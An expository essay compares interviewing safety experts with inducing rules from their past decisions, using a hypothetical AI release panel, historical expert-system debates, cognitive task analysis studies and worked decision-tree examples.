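# Interviewing safety experts versus learning from their past decisions

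## Two ways of recording what a safety expert knows

There are two established ways to record what an expert knows. An interviewer can ask her how she decides and write down the answers, or an analyst can collect her past decisions and work out a rule that reproduces them. Artificial intelligence researchers began comparing the two methods in the 1970s, when they were trying to put the knowledge of doctors, chemists and plant pathologists into computer programs. The same choice arises wherever safety depends on the judgement of a few experienced people.

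Suppose a company that builds frontier AI systems (general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability reached so far) has a review panel. Before each launch, the panel reads a file of test results and decides whether to release the system or hold it back. It has decided a hundred cases, sixty releases and forty holds, and its most senior members are about to leave. The company could spend some weeks asking these members what they look for and how likely they think various failures are. It could also keep the hundred files and try to learn from them how the panel decides.

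The interviews would yield elicited rules, which are rules or estimates that an expert states when asked, such as "Hold any system that behaves differently when it detects a test" or "about a one in fifty chance of misuse." If the company wants probabilities from several experts, it can use structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining them. The hundred files are a decision record, a set of past cases, each with its known features and the expert's decision, and sometimes the reasons and outcome. Induced rules are rules or formulas that an algorithm or, more recently, a language model works out from such a record.

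### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

The choice between the two methods first became pressing for builders of expert systems, programs that give advice in a narrow field by applying if–then rules. In the 1970s people wrote these rules by hand. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum gave the name "knowledge engineer" to someone who works intensively with a specialist, turns the specialist's knowledge into rules, runs the program on further cases and returns to the specialist when the program gets one wrong. One of his examples was PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Its engineers used a hundred carefully chosen cases to get 55 rules from a lung physiologist in San Francisco. Gaps and contradictions in the emerging rules sometimes surprised the physiologist.

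PUFF took less than fifty hours of the expert's time and less than ten weeks of engineering work, which Feigenbaum thought remarkably quick. That is still only about one rule per engineer per day. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, put the typical rate at a few rules a day and noted that a complex task might need hundreds or even thousands. At three rules a day, writing a thousand rules would take well over a working year.

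Feigenbaum called the acquisition of expert knowledge "the bottleneck problem" and thought the experts were partly the cause. Much of what they know is tacit, meaning that it shows in what they do but they cannot readily put it into words. The expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". Feigenbaum still believed that interviews could bring this knowledge out through patient work on many specific problems. But he used the word "bottleneck" while introducing Meta-DENDRAL, a program that inferred rules of chemistry from recorded measurements, so an alternative to interviewing was already available.

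Donald Michie, who led a machine intelligence laboratory in Edinburgh, thought interviews had a more basic problem than slowness. In a 1984 talk, *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Michie 1985), he claimed that the more complex a skill is, the larger the part of it that the expert cannot put into words. He called his laboratory's tests of this "conclusive", though the talk contains no figures from them. If he was right, interviews fail worst on the judgements that are hardest to replace. His remedy came from watching how masters train apprentices. Masters mostly work through a graded series of examples, from which the apprentice picks up the skill, rather than reciting rules. A program that could learn from examples might pick up the skill in the same way.

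Such programs existed by then. Ross Quinlan had written one, ID3, after Michie set a hard chess problem as a class exercise at Stanford in 1978. ID3 takes a list of cases, each with the same features and a verdict, and builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the features that ends in a verdict. Ryszard Michalski was developing his own induction methods at the University of Illinois. Michalski and Chilausky (1999), first published in 1980, compared interviewing with induction on the diagnosis of soybean disease.

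Learning rules from past decisions still required an expert. Michie conceded that somebody has to choose which features to measure, and he knew of no source for them except the specialist. He was confident that specialists could name the relevant features, along with some irrelevant ones that the algorithm would discard. So rule induction begins with a kind of short interview, and any important feature that nobody mentions then will be missing from every rule.

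In *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction* (1987), Brian Bloomfield, a systems researcher at the Open University, argued that the proposal had moved the difficulty without solving it. He asked why experts who cannot explain the basis of their skill should be able to pick a set of examples that covers it. He also questioned whether an induced rule reproduces the rule in the expert's head or is only a formula that fits her decisions. Bratko and Michie replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Some comments on rule induction*, that experts' ability to supply good examples was "a regular empirical finding", and cited the soybean experiment. They did not address the status of induced rules. Michie disclosed that he was a director of the firm that sold the induction software Bloomfield had criticised.

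Bloomfield's first objection is strong against examples that an expert makes up or selects for teaching. It has less force against an archive like the panel's, because nobody picked those hundred cases to illustrate anything. But an archive may lack uncommon cases, as Quinlan acknowledged, whereas an expert who composes examples can take care to include them. Bloomfield added in his rejoinder, *More comments on rule induction*, that an interviewer can press for the reason behind a rule, including what causes what, while bare examples contain no reasons. The inductionists had not answered this point. He wanted a theory of which method suits which field, and thought a general claim for either was premature.

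### Matching the expert and being right

Part of the disagreement came from people testing different things. Michie described a student, Helmut Braun, who built a program to forecast the Dow Jones share index over the next fourteen days. Braun tried two sources of training cases, a professional forecaster's file of past predictions and the actual movements of the index. A program trained on the file learns to reproduce the forecaster's predictions, including the mistakes, while one trained on the index learns to predict the index itself, as far as share prices can be predicted.

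Fidelity is how closely a set of rules reproduces the expert's decisions on held-out cases, which analysts set aside at the start and use only for testing. PUFF's engineers measured fidelity by running the finished program on 150 new cases and counting how often it agreed with the expert. Accuracy is how often the expert or the rules are right about the world. Consistency is whether the expert or the rules give the same answer to the same case twice.

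An invented example shows how much these can differ. A lift inspector closes every lift that is more than thirty years old and passes the rest. An analyst works out her rule from past inspections and compares it with her decisions on twenty held-out lifts. Engineers then take all twenty apart and find that eight were dangerous, all because of worn brakes. Five of the eight dangerous lifts and four of the twelve sound ones were more than thirty years old. Some months later, the inspector rereads the twenty files without being told they are the same ones, and changes her mind about four.

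| | Agrees with the inspector's first decisions | Right about the danger | Same answer on a second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector | – | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| "Close if over thirty years old" | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| "Close if the brake is worn" | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| "Pass every lift" | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The age rule matches every one of the inspector's decisions, so it is wrong about the same seven lifts that she got wrong. Anyone who judged the rules by fidelity would reject the brake rule, which makes no mistakes. Consistency is the easiest of these qualities to achieve, since any fixed rule is consistent, even one that passes every lift. The inspector's own inconsistency also limits the fidelity that any rule can have. The age rule would match only sixteen of the twenty answers in her second set, and better analysis of the files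 would not change that.

Sometimes a record contains two cases with identical features but different decisions. Quinlan called such features "inadequate" because no rule that uses only those features can separate the two cases. The inspector may have noticed something the form has no box for, or she may have been inconsistent. Nobody can tell which from the form alone, but she might remember if asked.

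When an expert states probabilities, the counterpart of accuracy is calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. If she gives each of fifty events a ten per cent chance, about five should occur.

A good score on held-out cases does not show whether the rules will hold for cases unlike any before. Suppose the inspector was reacting to the sound of the motor rather than its age, and old motors happened to be the noisy ones. The age rule would match her decisions for as long as that remained true. If a manufacturer then brought out a lift with a new type of drive, the age rule would pass every one of them because they were new, however noisy they were. A change that makes new cases differ in kind from those the rules were built on is called distribution shift. Held-out cases from the old archive cannot reveal the problem because they predate the change.

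### Why safety judgements are a hard case

The lift example had two advantages that the release panel lacks. Eight of the twenty lifts were dangerous, which is a high proportion, and engineers could open the lifts up to inspect them.

Serious failures are rare, so a clean history is weak evidence. Suppose none of the panel's sixty releases has led to a serious failure. If each release had carried an independent five per cent chance of one, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none. It is therefore hard to tell from the archive whether the panel is very good or has been fairly lucky. The members' stated confidence has the same weakness, to the extent that they based it on those sixty releases.

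Some errors also do far more harm than others. Suppose that two systems in every two hundred would cause serious harm. A rule that releases everything is right 99 per cent of the time. A cautious rule that holds twenty systems, including both dangerous ones, makes eighteen needless holds and is right 91 per cent of the time. The cautious rule is still better if a serious failure is more than nine times as bad as a needless hold, and most failures that warrant convening a panel are far worse than that. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a safety rule, and an algorithm that counts all errors equally will lean towards releasing everything.

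Early inductionists knew that some mistakes are worse than others. The psychologist Earl Hunt's Concept Learning System of 1966, the ancestor of ID3, took into account how serious each kind of mistake would be as it built its decision tree. Quinlan replaced that calculation with a measure of information that ignores how serious mistakes are. Bloomfield later objected that some enthusiasts were proposing induced rules for aircraft landing and nuclear plant control, where one wrong classification could be disastrous. He wanted developers to estimate how serious such mistakes would be before choosing induction. Michie worried that in nuclear power stations and missile warning, an induced rule could perform well and still make no sense to a human expert, so that nobody could check it by reading it.

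When the panel releases a system, some evidence eventually emerges about whether that was wise. In the forty cases where the panel held a system, it never learned what the system would have done. The record therefore has selective outcomes, meaning that outcomes are seen only for cases the expert allowed to go ahead. An analyst can still measure fidelity on all hundred files, because every file has a decision in it, but can measure accuracy on sixty at most. Interviewing the members does not fill the gap, because they never saw those outcomes either. They can usefully explain why they were worried, but they cannot report whether the worry was justified.

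Novelty makes all of this worse, and it may affect the two methods differently. Lavrač and Mozetič, in *Second generation knowledge acquisition methods and their application to medicine*, a review from the early 1990s, observed that experts usually recall a known answer to a simple problem but have to reason from first principles when a problem is difficult or unusual. An archive of mostly routine cases would then mostly record recalled answers and contain little of the reasoning that an unprecedented case requires. An interviewer could at least ask for that reasoning.

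But the experts may have little relevant knowledge to give. Stefik and Conway (1982), in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, noted that the usual way of building expert systems assumes that the knowledge exists and that some expert has it and can articulate it. They were writing about chip design, where they had found that these assumptions did not strictly hold. The assumptions are at least as doubtful for a frontier AI system with an ability that no earlier system had. A rule learned from the panel's archive will usually still return a verdict on such a system, because it needs only a file with the right entries filled in. The departing members might notice that the case is strange and decline to treat it as routine, but the sixty releases and forty holds can't show whether their estimate of the danger would be any good.

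## How interviews draw out expert knowledge, and what they miss

What the company learns from interviewing its departing panel members will depend a good deal on how it asks. "What makes a system unsafe?" tends to draw out general principles already in the company's own policy, while "Tell me about the system you held in March" prompts a member to recall a specific case and what was odd about it. Since the 1950s, psychologists and engineers have developed several structured ways of asking, now grouped under the name cognitive task analysis. They use these methods to find out what a skilled person notices and decides while doing a job, including the parts she would not think to mention.

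### Four techniques

In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer prepares a list of questions but can follow up any answer. Hoffman's *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (2005) contains ready-made lists. He advises interviewers to study the manuals first. When he worked with people who interpret aerial photographs, he saw no sense in spending an expert's time on questions such as "What is limestone?" One of his lists, the knowledge audit, covers things that experts usually do better than beginners. Interviewers use it to ask whether the data or the equipment ever conflicted with the expert's own judgement, and whether she ever noticed something that others missed. They then ask whether she was right, a question that is easily forgotten.

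This kind of interview is good at finding knowledge that no official document contains. A weather forecaster told Hoffman's team that she predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the visible floors of the buildings. If the tenth floor was still invisible at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch. An algorithm could not have learned this rule from her past forecasts unless somebody had recorded how many floors were visible.

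In a think-aloud session, the expert says whatever passes through her mind as she works through a case, while the interviewer does little more than remind her to keep talking. An analyst then cuts the transcript into short statements and labels each one, for example as reading a result or forming a suspicion. The labelled transcript shows the order in which she looked at the evidence and what she made of it at each stage. It can reveal habits that a panel member might never think to mention in an interview, such as turning to the failed tests before reading the summary. However, each session covers only one case and leaves the analyst with a long transcript.

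In the critical decision method, an interviewer asks an expert to recall a hard case in which her skill made a difference. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor described the method in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (1989), after Gary Klein's research group had used it to study how fire commanders make decisions. The expert tells the story once without interruption. The interviewer then builds a timeline, reads it back for her to correct, and marks the points where her view of the situation changed or where she could have acted differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what she saw, what she expected to happen next, and what other options she considered. The interviewer finishes with "what if" questions, such as what she would have done if one of the warning signs had been absent, or what a beginner would have got wrong.

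An invented exchange shows what the probes do. A panel member says she held a system because its safety results "looked wrong". The interviewer asks what she had expected to see. She says the system refused every dangerous request on the standard test, while the previous version had refused about nine in ten. The interviewer says this sounds like an improvement. She replies that it would be, but the system refused only eight in ten when the testers reworded the requests. The interviewer asks whether she would have held it if the reworded score had also gone up, and she says she would have released it. The interviewer then asks about a gap of five points between the two scores. She says she would have accepted five, but at ten she would want an explanation. The interviewer now has a condition that somebody else can apply, which is to hold a system if it refuses dangerous requests at least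 ten percentage points more often on the standard test than on reworded versions.

Her answer about the two scores deserves more trust than her answer about the ten-point threshold, because she had both scores in front of her when she made the decision and anyone can look them up in the file. She may not have had a threshold in mind until the interviewer asked for one.

In a repertory grid interview, the expert compares cases instead of stating rules. The clinical psychologist George Kelly devised the method in the 1950s to find out how his patients saw the people in their lives. The interviewer picks three cases that the expert knows and asks how two of them are alike but different from the third. Her answer supplies the two ends of a scale, such as "behaves the same when watched" and "behaves differently when watched". She rates every case on that scale, and the interviewer repeats the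 process with another three cases until she runs out of new distinctions. A small invented grid for the release panel might look like this.

| Scale, from 1 to 5 | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same when watched (1) – different when watched (5) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Failures repeat reliably (1) – failures come and go (5) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Few users (1) – open to the public (5) | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

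The analyst compares the rows by adding up the differences between their ratings. The first two rows differ by 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2, out of a possible 16, while the first and third differ by 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8. The analyst can then ask the expert whether behaving differently when watched and failing erratically are the same worry to her. The grid helps find features, so it is a natural preparation for rule induction. But an expert can usually think of some difference between any three cases, and that difference may play no part in her decisions.

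### What neonatal nurses noticed

The best-known success of these methods came from wards for premature babies. For *Critical decision method*, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed 17 nurses with an average of 13 years' experience. Such nurses often sense that a baby is becoming seriously ill before laboratory tests confirm it, and many attribute this to intuition. The researchers asked the nurses to describe incidents in which their own assessment had made a difference, and questioned them closely about what they had seen. The interviews produced 70 cues, 25 of which did not appear in the medical and training literature of the time.

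That is strong evidence that interviews can bring out expert knowledge that textbooks lack, but weaker evidence that all 25 cues are good ones. Nurses remember the babies they were right about, and a cue that came up in several of those cases might be just as common in healthy babies.

Laura Militello, who worked at Klein's company, used a better set of questions in a follow-up study, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (1995). She studied necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of a baby's bowel and kills 20 to 40 per cent of the babies who get it. She asked each nurse for a case where they had correctly suspected the disease, then for a false alarm and a case they had missed or mistaken for something else. The interviews lasted one and a half to two hours. Fourteen of the nurses were highly experienced, averaging ten years in neonatal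 intensive care, and five had one to three years.

Militello divided the stories at every point where the nurse's view of the baby changed, which gave 117 stages. For each stage she recorded the cues, how worried the nurse was, whether she suspected the disease and what she did. To check whether the transcripts were being read consistently, two people independently labelled a sample of 24 stages. Militello measured their agreement with kappa, a score that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. They scored 0.81 on the cues and 0.82 on the level of worry, but only 0.50 on what the nurse did. Wong (2003), in *Critical Decision Method data analysis*, complained that the two main publications on the method cover the interview but give little guidance on analysing the answers.

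The nursing textbooks listed the signs of the disease without separating early from late ones. The interviews drew out rules that did separate them, and that a new nurse could use the next day. When nurses saw one or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly or undigested food in the stomach, they started watching for more. When they saw two or more of these together with signs of infection, such as a change of colour or activity, they usually told a doctor or the nurse in charge. When they saw a late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, they called a doctor immediately.

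However, Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experienced nurses and the newer ones. She suggested that two years might be enough to learn how to assess the disease. It's also possible that the interviews brought out what everybody on the ward knew and missed whatever the veterans did better. With only five newer nurses, a modest difference would have been hard to see. Militello did not test the rules on other babies, so the accuracy of the rules remained unknown.

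### Whether people know their own reasons

All of this assumes that people can report how they decided. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling more than we can know*, argued that they often can't. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the one on the far right and 12 per cent the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers mentioned things like the knit and the weave. Nobody mentioned position, and almost all denied that it could have had any effect.

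Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining a choice often work out what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as an onlooker would. In several of their studies, people who had not taken part guessed the same reasons that the participants gave. If experts do this too, an interviewer may record an expert's theory of good practice and mistake it for what the expert does. Rules based on that theory could even be better than the expert's decisions, but they would have low fidelity to those decisions. Bloomfield raised a related worry that experts might drift into telling knowledge engineers what the engineers wanted to hear.

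Klein's most famous case shows how hard it is to rule out hindsight in an expert's account. A fire lieutenant was fighting what seemed to be a small kitchen fire when he suddenly ordered his crew out of the house. Moments later the floor fell in, because the main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant credited extrasensory perception. Under questioning he recalled that the living room had been too hot for such a small fire, that the water had not had its usual effect, and that the fire had been strangely quiet. Any fire officer can learn from this explanation. But the interviewer already knew about the basement, and nobody can check whether the quiet influenced the lieutenant or only came to seem important afterwards.

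Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal reports as data*, replied that some reports are much better than others. They argued that people can accurately report the information they are attending to at the time. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 can say the intermediate numbers aloud as they come up, or recall them just after finishing. She cannot report steps that never entered her attention, and practice removes steps from attention, so a skilled person may have less to report than a learner. If an interviewer asks her why she did something, she may have to make up an answer because there is nothing to retrieve. Ericsson and Simon thought many of Nisbett and Wilson's questions were of this type. The shoppers had probably never thought about the position of the stockings, so they had no memory of it to report.

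The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests, since neither thinks that people have reliable access to the causes of their choices. Ericsson and Simon claim that a person's reports of what she is thinking about are still good evidence, as long as she makes them at the time or very soon after and nobody asks her to explain herself.

Part of that claim is easy to test, because if speaking changed how people think, it should also change how well they perform. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) pooled 94 studies that compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it silently. Simply thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03, indistinguishable from zero). People who were asked to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than the silent group. An expert who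 explains her decisions as she makes them may therefore not be deciding in her usual way.

The meta-analysis shows that thinking aloud has little effect on performance. The reports may still be incomplete, since an expert could perform normally while mentioning only a fraction of what guides her.

This dispute gives reason to trust answers to some of the critical decision method's questions more than others. "What did you see?" is a fair question by Ericsson and Simon's standard, although the expert often answers it months later. "What would you have done if the reworded score had been higher?" is about something that never happened, so the expert can only predict what she would have done. An interviewer can still use her prediction, but ought to check it by showing her a file with that higher score. Some experts also have reasons to hold back. In *Critical Incident Technique*, the US Agency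 for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that people may be reluctant to take part when others may scrutinise their performance, and calls the reliability of incident interviews "questionable". A panel member who privately regrets a release has a reason to choose a different case to talk about.

### Where the 70 per cent figure comes from

Writers on these methods often estimate how much experts leave out. Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, state that experts omit about 70 per cent of their decisions when they describe how to do a complex task. If that held for every kind of expert, a record of the panel's own account of its work would miss most of its decisions. But the studies behind the figure are mostly small and concern surgeons.

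Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons at the University of Southern California as each taught a colonoscopy to a junior doctor. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. A researcher then went through the films with the surgeons in structured interviews, asking about each decision. The team used these interviews to list 26 essential steps and, separately, the decision points, then checked how many of each the surgeons had mentioned while teaching.

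| | Steps for which the surgeon said what to do | Steps for which the surgeon explained how | Decision points described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

On average the surgeons left out about 65 per cent of the decision points. The paper's text gives the total as fourteen, but its abstract and printed list have sixteen. Surgeon B's score of 25 per cent and surgeon C's 38 per cent correspond to whole numbers of decision points only if the total is sixteen, so B mentioned four and C mentioned six.

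Sullivan and colleagues define omissions rather broadly. Their list pools the answers of all three surgeons, so a surgeon loses marks for not mentioning a decision that only a colleague would make. Some decisions also depend on the patient. For example, the choice between two kinds of wire loop for removing growths may not come up if the patient has none, and the team filmed each surgeon only once. The list of steps includes getting the patient's consent and checking the equipment, which a surgeon could easily describe but might not think worth mentioning. The team had only one analyst and no independent standard for the procedure, and they acknowledge both limits.

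The method could also understate the problem. The lists came from interviews, so anything the surgeons also failed to mention there would not be on the lists and would not count as missing.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), a later study at the same university, dealt with part of this. It covers the cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut in the neck to let a patient breathe. Three experts taught the procedure on film, and the researchers interviewed three more surgeons while compiling a list of 46 steps. On average, the experts' filmed lessons left out 73 per cent of the decisions, 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge and 51 per cent of the actions. But the list contained only five decisions, so each one left out changes an expert's score by 20 percentage points.

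In the same study, the experts described 44 per cent of the steps at the start of their interviews, before any prompting. Prompting raised this to 66 per cent, but the interview with any one expert still missed about a third of the list, which other surgeons had helped to fill.

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, found that surgeons describing a procedure from memory left out almost 70 per cent of the information a novice would need. This figure covers both actions and decisions. Richard Clark and Maura Sullivan worked on both this study and the colonoscopy study, so the two figures agree partly because the same people used similar methods.

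The evidence indicates that surgeons who describe a practised procedure without prompting leave out more than half of what they and their colleagues consider essential. It is uncertain how far this applies to a release panel. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to automation, meaning that a skill repeated for years no longer needs conscious attention. A panel that reads a file for days and argues about it has to put many of its reasons into words, so its members may leave out less. They may also leave out different things, such as a first impression that led them to read some pages more closely than others.

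### Which techniques work better

Mike Burton, Nigel Shadbolt and colleagues ran some of the first controlled comparisons of these techniques in the late 1980s, using classification tasks such as identifying igneous rocks. They compared structured interviews and thinking aloud with card sorting and laddering. In card sorting, the expert sorts cards labelled with cases into piles and explains the piles. In laddering, the interviewer asks for the broader and narrower categories around each item. The researchers converted the results to a common form to compare how much each technique produced. Thinking aloud took a long time and yielded relatively little. Card sorting and laddering did at least as well as the interview and took less time, although experts seldom do anything like them at work.

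Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues (1995), in *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, reviewed this work and Hoffman's own comparisons. They found unstructured interviews less efficient than structured ones and specially designed tasks, and sensibly recommended combining techniques. But these comparisons mostly measure how much knowledge a technique produces per hour, and an expert who produces forty rules in an afternoon may follow only ten of them. Thinking aloud did badly on quantity, but it is arguably the best technique for recording what an expert attends to while deciding.

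Training experiments come closer to testing whether the knowledge is any good. LearnLab's *Cognitive task analysis*, a reference page from a centre for research on learning, reproduces a summary by Clark, Feldon and colleagues (2007) of several such experiments. In one, new doctors learned to insert a catheter into a large vein. Half heard a lecture based on structured interviews with two experts, and the other half heard an expert explain the procedure from memory. When they later treated patients, the doctors taught from the interviews needed fewer attempts with the needle and less help. In another experiment, analysts used interviews to rebuild a radar repair course, and its students solved more than twice as many faults as students on the old course.

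These are good results for interviewing, because a rule has to be correct, not just plausible, to work on a vein or a broken radar set. However, the catheter lecture drew on two experts and the other lecture on one, and a second expert would probably help whatever the technique. The same summary includes a meta-analysis of seven studies with a very large average gain of 1.72 standard deviations, but this is the gain from before training to after it, so it includes whatever students would have learned from an ordinary course.

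### Interviews conducted by language models

Interviewing well takes a lot of time. Sullivan and colleagues estimated that their analysis of one procedure took about 30 hours, and cited a usual range of 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of expertise. Most studies are therefore small. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, by Militello, Salwei and colleagues, describes a rare exception, in which 102 anaesthetists worked through simulated emergencies and answered questions after each one. A simulation avoids some of the problems with remembered incidents, because the expert has only just made the decision and the researchers know what she saw. But one of the main difficulties in this study was getting a large team of interviewers to ask questions in the same way.

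A language model could ask every expert the same questions at little cost, and some researchers have begun to build such interviewers. Zuin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, designed one that goes from employee to employee and pieces together a description of the company's data. In 864 simulations it recovered 94.9 per cent of the information. But the employees were simulated, and could give all their information once asked the right question. The test therefore measured how well the program finds the right person to ask, but not how well it handles people who know more than they can put into words.

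*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) mentions this study and another by Kuks and colleagues (2025) as examples of models that gather knowledge by questioning employees. The paper's own model learned from what expert teachers did, and its guidance proved more useful than guidance from interviews with experts. Human researchers conducted those interviews, so the comparison is little evidence of how well a model would interview. To find that out, researchers would need to have a model and a trained interviewer question comparable groups of real experts, then test both sets of rules on held-out cases.

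## How rules and formulas are learned from past decisions

An analyst who has the panel's files but cannot interview its members can try to work out how they decide. A program can search the files for if–then rules, a language model can read them and write rules in words, or a statistician can fit a formula that gives each feature a weight.

### A decision tree worked by hand

To see how a program such as Quinlan's ID3 builds a decision tree, suppose a panel reviewed ten systems, released seven and held three. The file on each system records whether it failed a test for dangerous abilities, whether outsiders tested it, and whether the company planned to limit who could use it.

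| Danger test | Outside testing | Limited access | Number of systems | Panel's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Yes | Yes | 2 | Release |
| Failed | No | No | 3 | Hold |
| Passed | Yes | Yes | 1 | Release |
| Passed | Yes | No | 1 | Release |
| Passed | No | No | 3 | Release |

ID3 looks for the question that best separates releases from holds. It measures how mixed a group of decisions is by its entropy. With two possible verdicts, entropy is −p log₂ p − q log₂ q, where p is the share of releases and q is the share of holds. It is 0 when every decision in the group is the same, and 1 when half are releases and half are holds. For seven releases and three holds, it is 0.881.

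A question about the danger test splits the files into two groups of five. The panel released every system that passed, so that group has an entropy of 0. It released two of the systems that failed and held three, which gives that group an entropy of 0.971. The average over all ten files is 0.485, so the question lowers the entropy by 0.396. This reduction is called the information gain, and ID3 calculates it for every feature.

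| First question | If yes | If no | Average entropy afterwards | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it fail the danger test? | 2 released, 3 held | 5 released | 0.485 | 0.40 |
| Did outsiders test it? | 4 released | 3 released, 3 held | 0.600 | 0.28 |
| Is access limited? | 3 released | 4 released, 3 held | 0.690 | 0.19 |

The danger test has the largest gain, so it becomes the first question in the tree. Every system that passes goes straight to "release". The program then needs a second question for the five systems that failed. Outsiders tested both released ones and none of the held ones, so a question about outside testing sorts all five correctly. But the company also limited access to those two systems, so a question about access works just as well. The program has to break the tie, perhaps by taking whichever feature comes first in the table.

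In the panel's ten past decisions, outside testing and limited access always appeared together when a system failed the danger test. A method that learns rules from these decisions may therefore produce "Hold a system that failed the danger test unless outsiders tested it" or "Hold a system that failed the danger test unless access is limited", since both match all ten. If the next system fails the danger test and has limited access but no outside testing, it would be held under the first rule and released under the second. The panel may even have required both safeguards, since that rule also fits the ten decisions. More calculation on the same decisions cannot show which rule the panel followed.

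Kalkanis and Conroy (1991), in *Principles of induction and approaches to attribute based induction*, illustrate the same difficulty with plus and minus signs scattered on a board. Either a circle or a square can separate the pluses from the minuses. "Inductive bias" is whatever makes a program prefer one of two rules that fit equally well. In the release example, the bias could be as trivial as the order of the columns, and somebody reading the finished tree could not tell.

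As Bloomfield pointed out, adding one case to the record can also change a tree a good deal. For example, the panel might hold, perhaps by mistake, an eleventh system that passed the danger test and had neither safeguard. The information gains would then become 0.15 for the danger test, 0.32 for outside testing and 0.22 for limited access. The tree would begin with outside testing, then use the danger test, and would not use limited access. The tie would disappear, although the new case contains no evidence about how the panel treats systems that fail the danger test.

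The basic versions of these programs searched for a description that classified every training case perfectly (Clark and Niblett, 1989, *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*), so they would include a panel's mistakes in the rules along with its policy. Later programs "prune" the tree, which means they stop adding questions, or cut off branches, when too few cases support them. Pruning usually helps on held-out cases, but it is riskier with a safety record, because a branch based on a single case could reflect either a mistake or the one time the panel met and recognised a rare danger.

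### If–then rules that cover cases

Michalski's AQ programs, one of which he used in the soybean comparison, produce a separate set of if–then rules for each verdict. Clark and Niblett describe a simple version, which picks a case at random as a "seed" and looks for combinations of conditions that fit the seed but no case with a different verdict. It keeps the combination that covers the most cases with the seed's verdict. Then it picks a new seed from the uncovered cases and repeats the process until none are left.

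To write a rule for holds, the program might take one of the three held systems as its seed. It starts with a rule that has no conditions and so covers every system, then compares the seed with the most similar system that the panel released. That system also had neither safeguard but passed the danger test, so the program adds the condition "failed the danger test". The rule still covers the two systems that failed the test but were released. To exclude them, the program can add either "not tested by outsiders" or "access not limited". Either rule covers all three holds and no releases, so AQ ends in the same tie as ID3.

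Because the program writes the rules for releases separately, it may break the tie differently there. It could finish with these three rules:

- Hold a system if it failed the danger test and access is not limited.
- Release a system if it passed the danger test.
- Release a system if outsiders tested it.

A system that failed the danger test and has limited access but no outside testing fits none of the rules. Clark and Niblett's version gives such a case the most common verdict in the record, which here is "release". *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, by Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues, describes a more careful method, which scores how nearly the case fits each rule and gives more weight to rules that cover more of the record. "Release" scores 0.40 and "hold" scores 0.15. Both programs would release a system that failed a danger test, in circumstances the panel had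 never faced, largely because the panel releases most systems. Anyone who uses induced rules for safety ought to check what the program does with unmatched cases, and probably make "hold" the default.

Michalski and colleagues also tested how many rules a program needs. They used three sets of hospital records from Ljubljana, building rules from 70 per cent of the cases and testing them on the rest. For breast cancer, the program produced 41 rules to predict whether the disease would return, and they were right 66 per cent of the time. When the researchers kept only the broadest rule for each of the two outcomes, accuracy rose to 68 per cent. Five specialists averaged 64 per cent. Most of the other 39 rules had apparently reflected chance patterns in the training cases.

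The same kind of cut, from 104 rules to 20, lowered accuracy from 39 to 29 per cent when the task was to find where in the body a cancer had started. Cancer specialists averaged 42 per cent. Narrow rules were useless in one set of records but valuable in another, and the researchers could tell which only because they had held-out cases with known answers. In the breast cancer test, those answers were the patients' actual outcomes five years after surgery, not the specialists' forecasts.

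### Asking a language model for the rule

ID3 and AQ both need somebody to turn the files into a table first, but a language model can read the files as the panel wrote them and propose rules in ordinary English. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) describes one way to do this. It reverses constitutional AI, a method of training a chatbot to follow a written list of principles, by starting with a set of choices and producing a list of principles that would explain them.

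The records are pairs of chatbot answers, each marked with the answer somebody preferred. A language model suggests principles that could explain the choices, such as "prefer the shorter answer". The program groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to the recorded pairs, and the program counts how often the principle leads to the answer the person chose. The few principles that do best form the constitution. As a final check, a model tries to reproduce the original choices using only the constitution.

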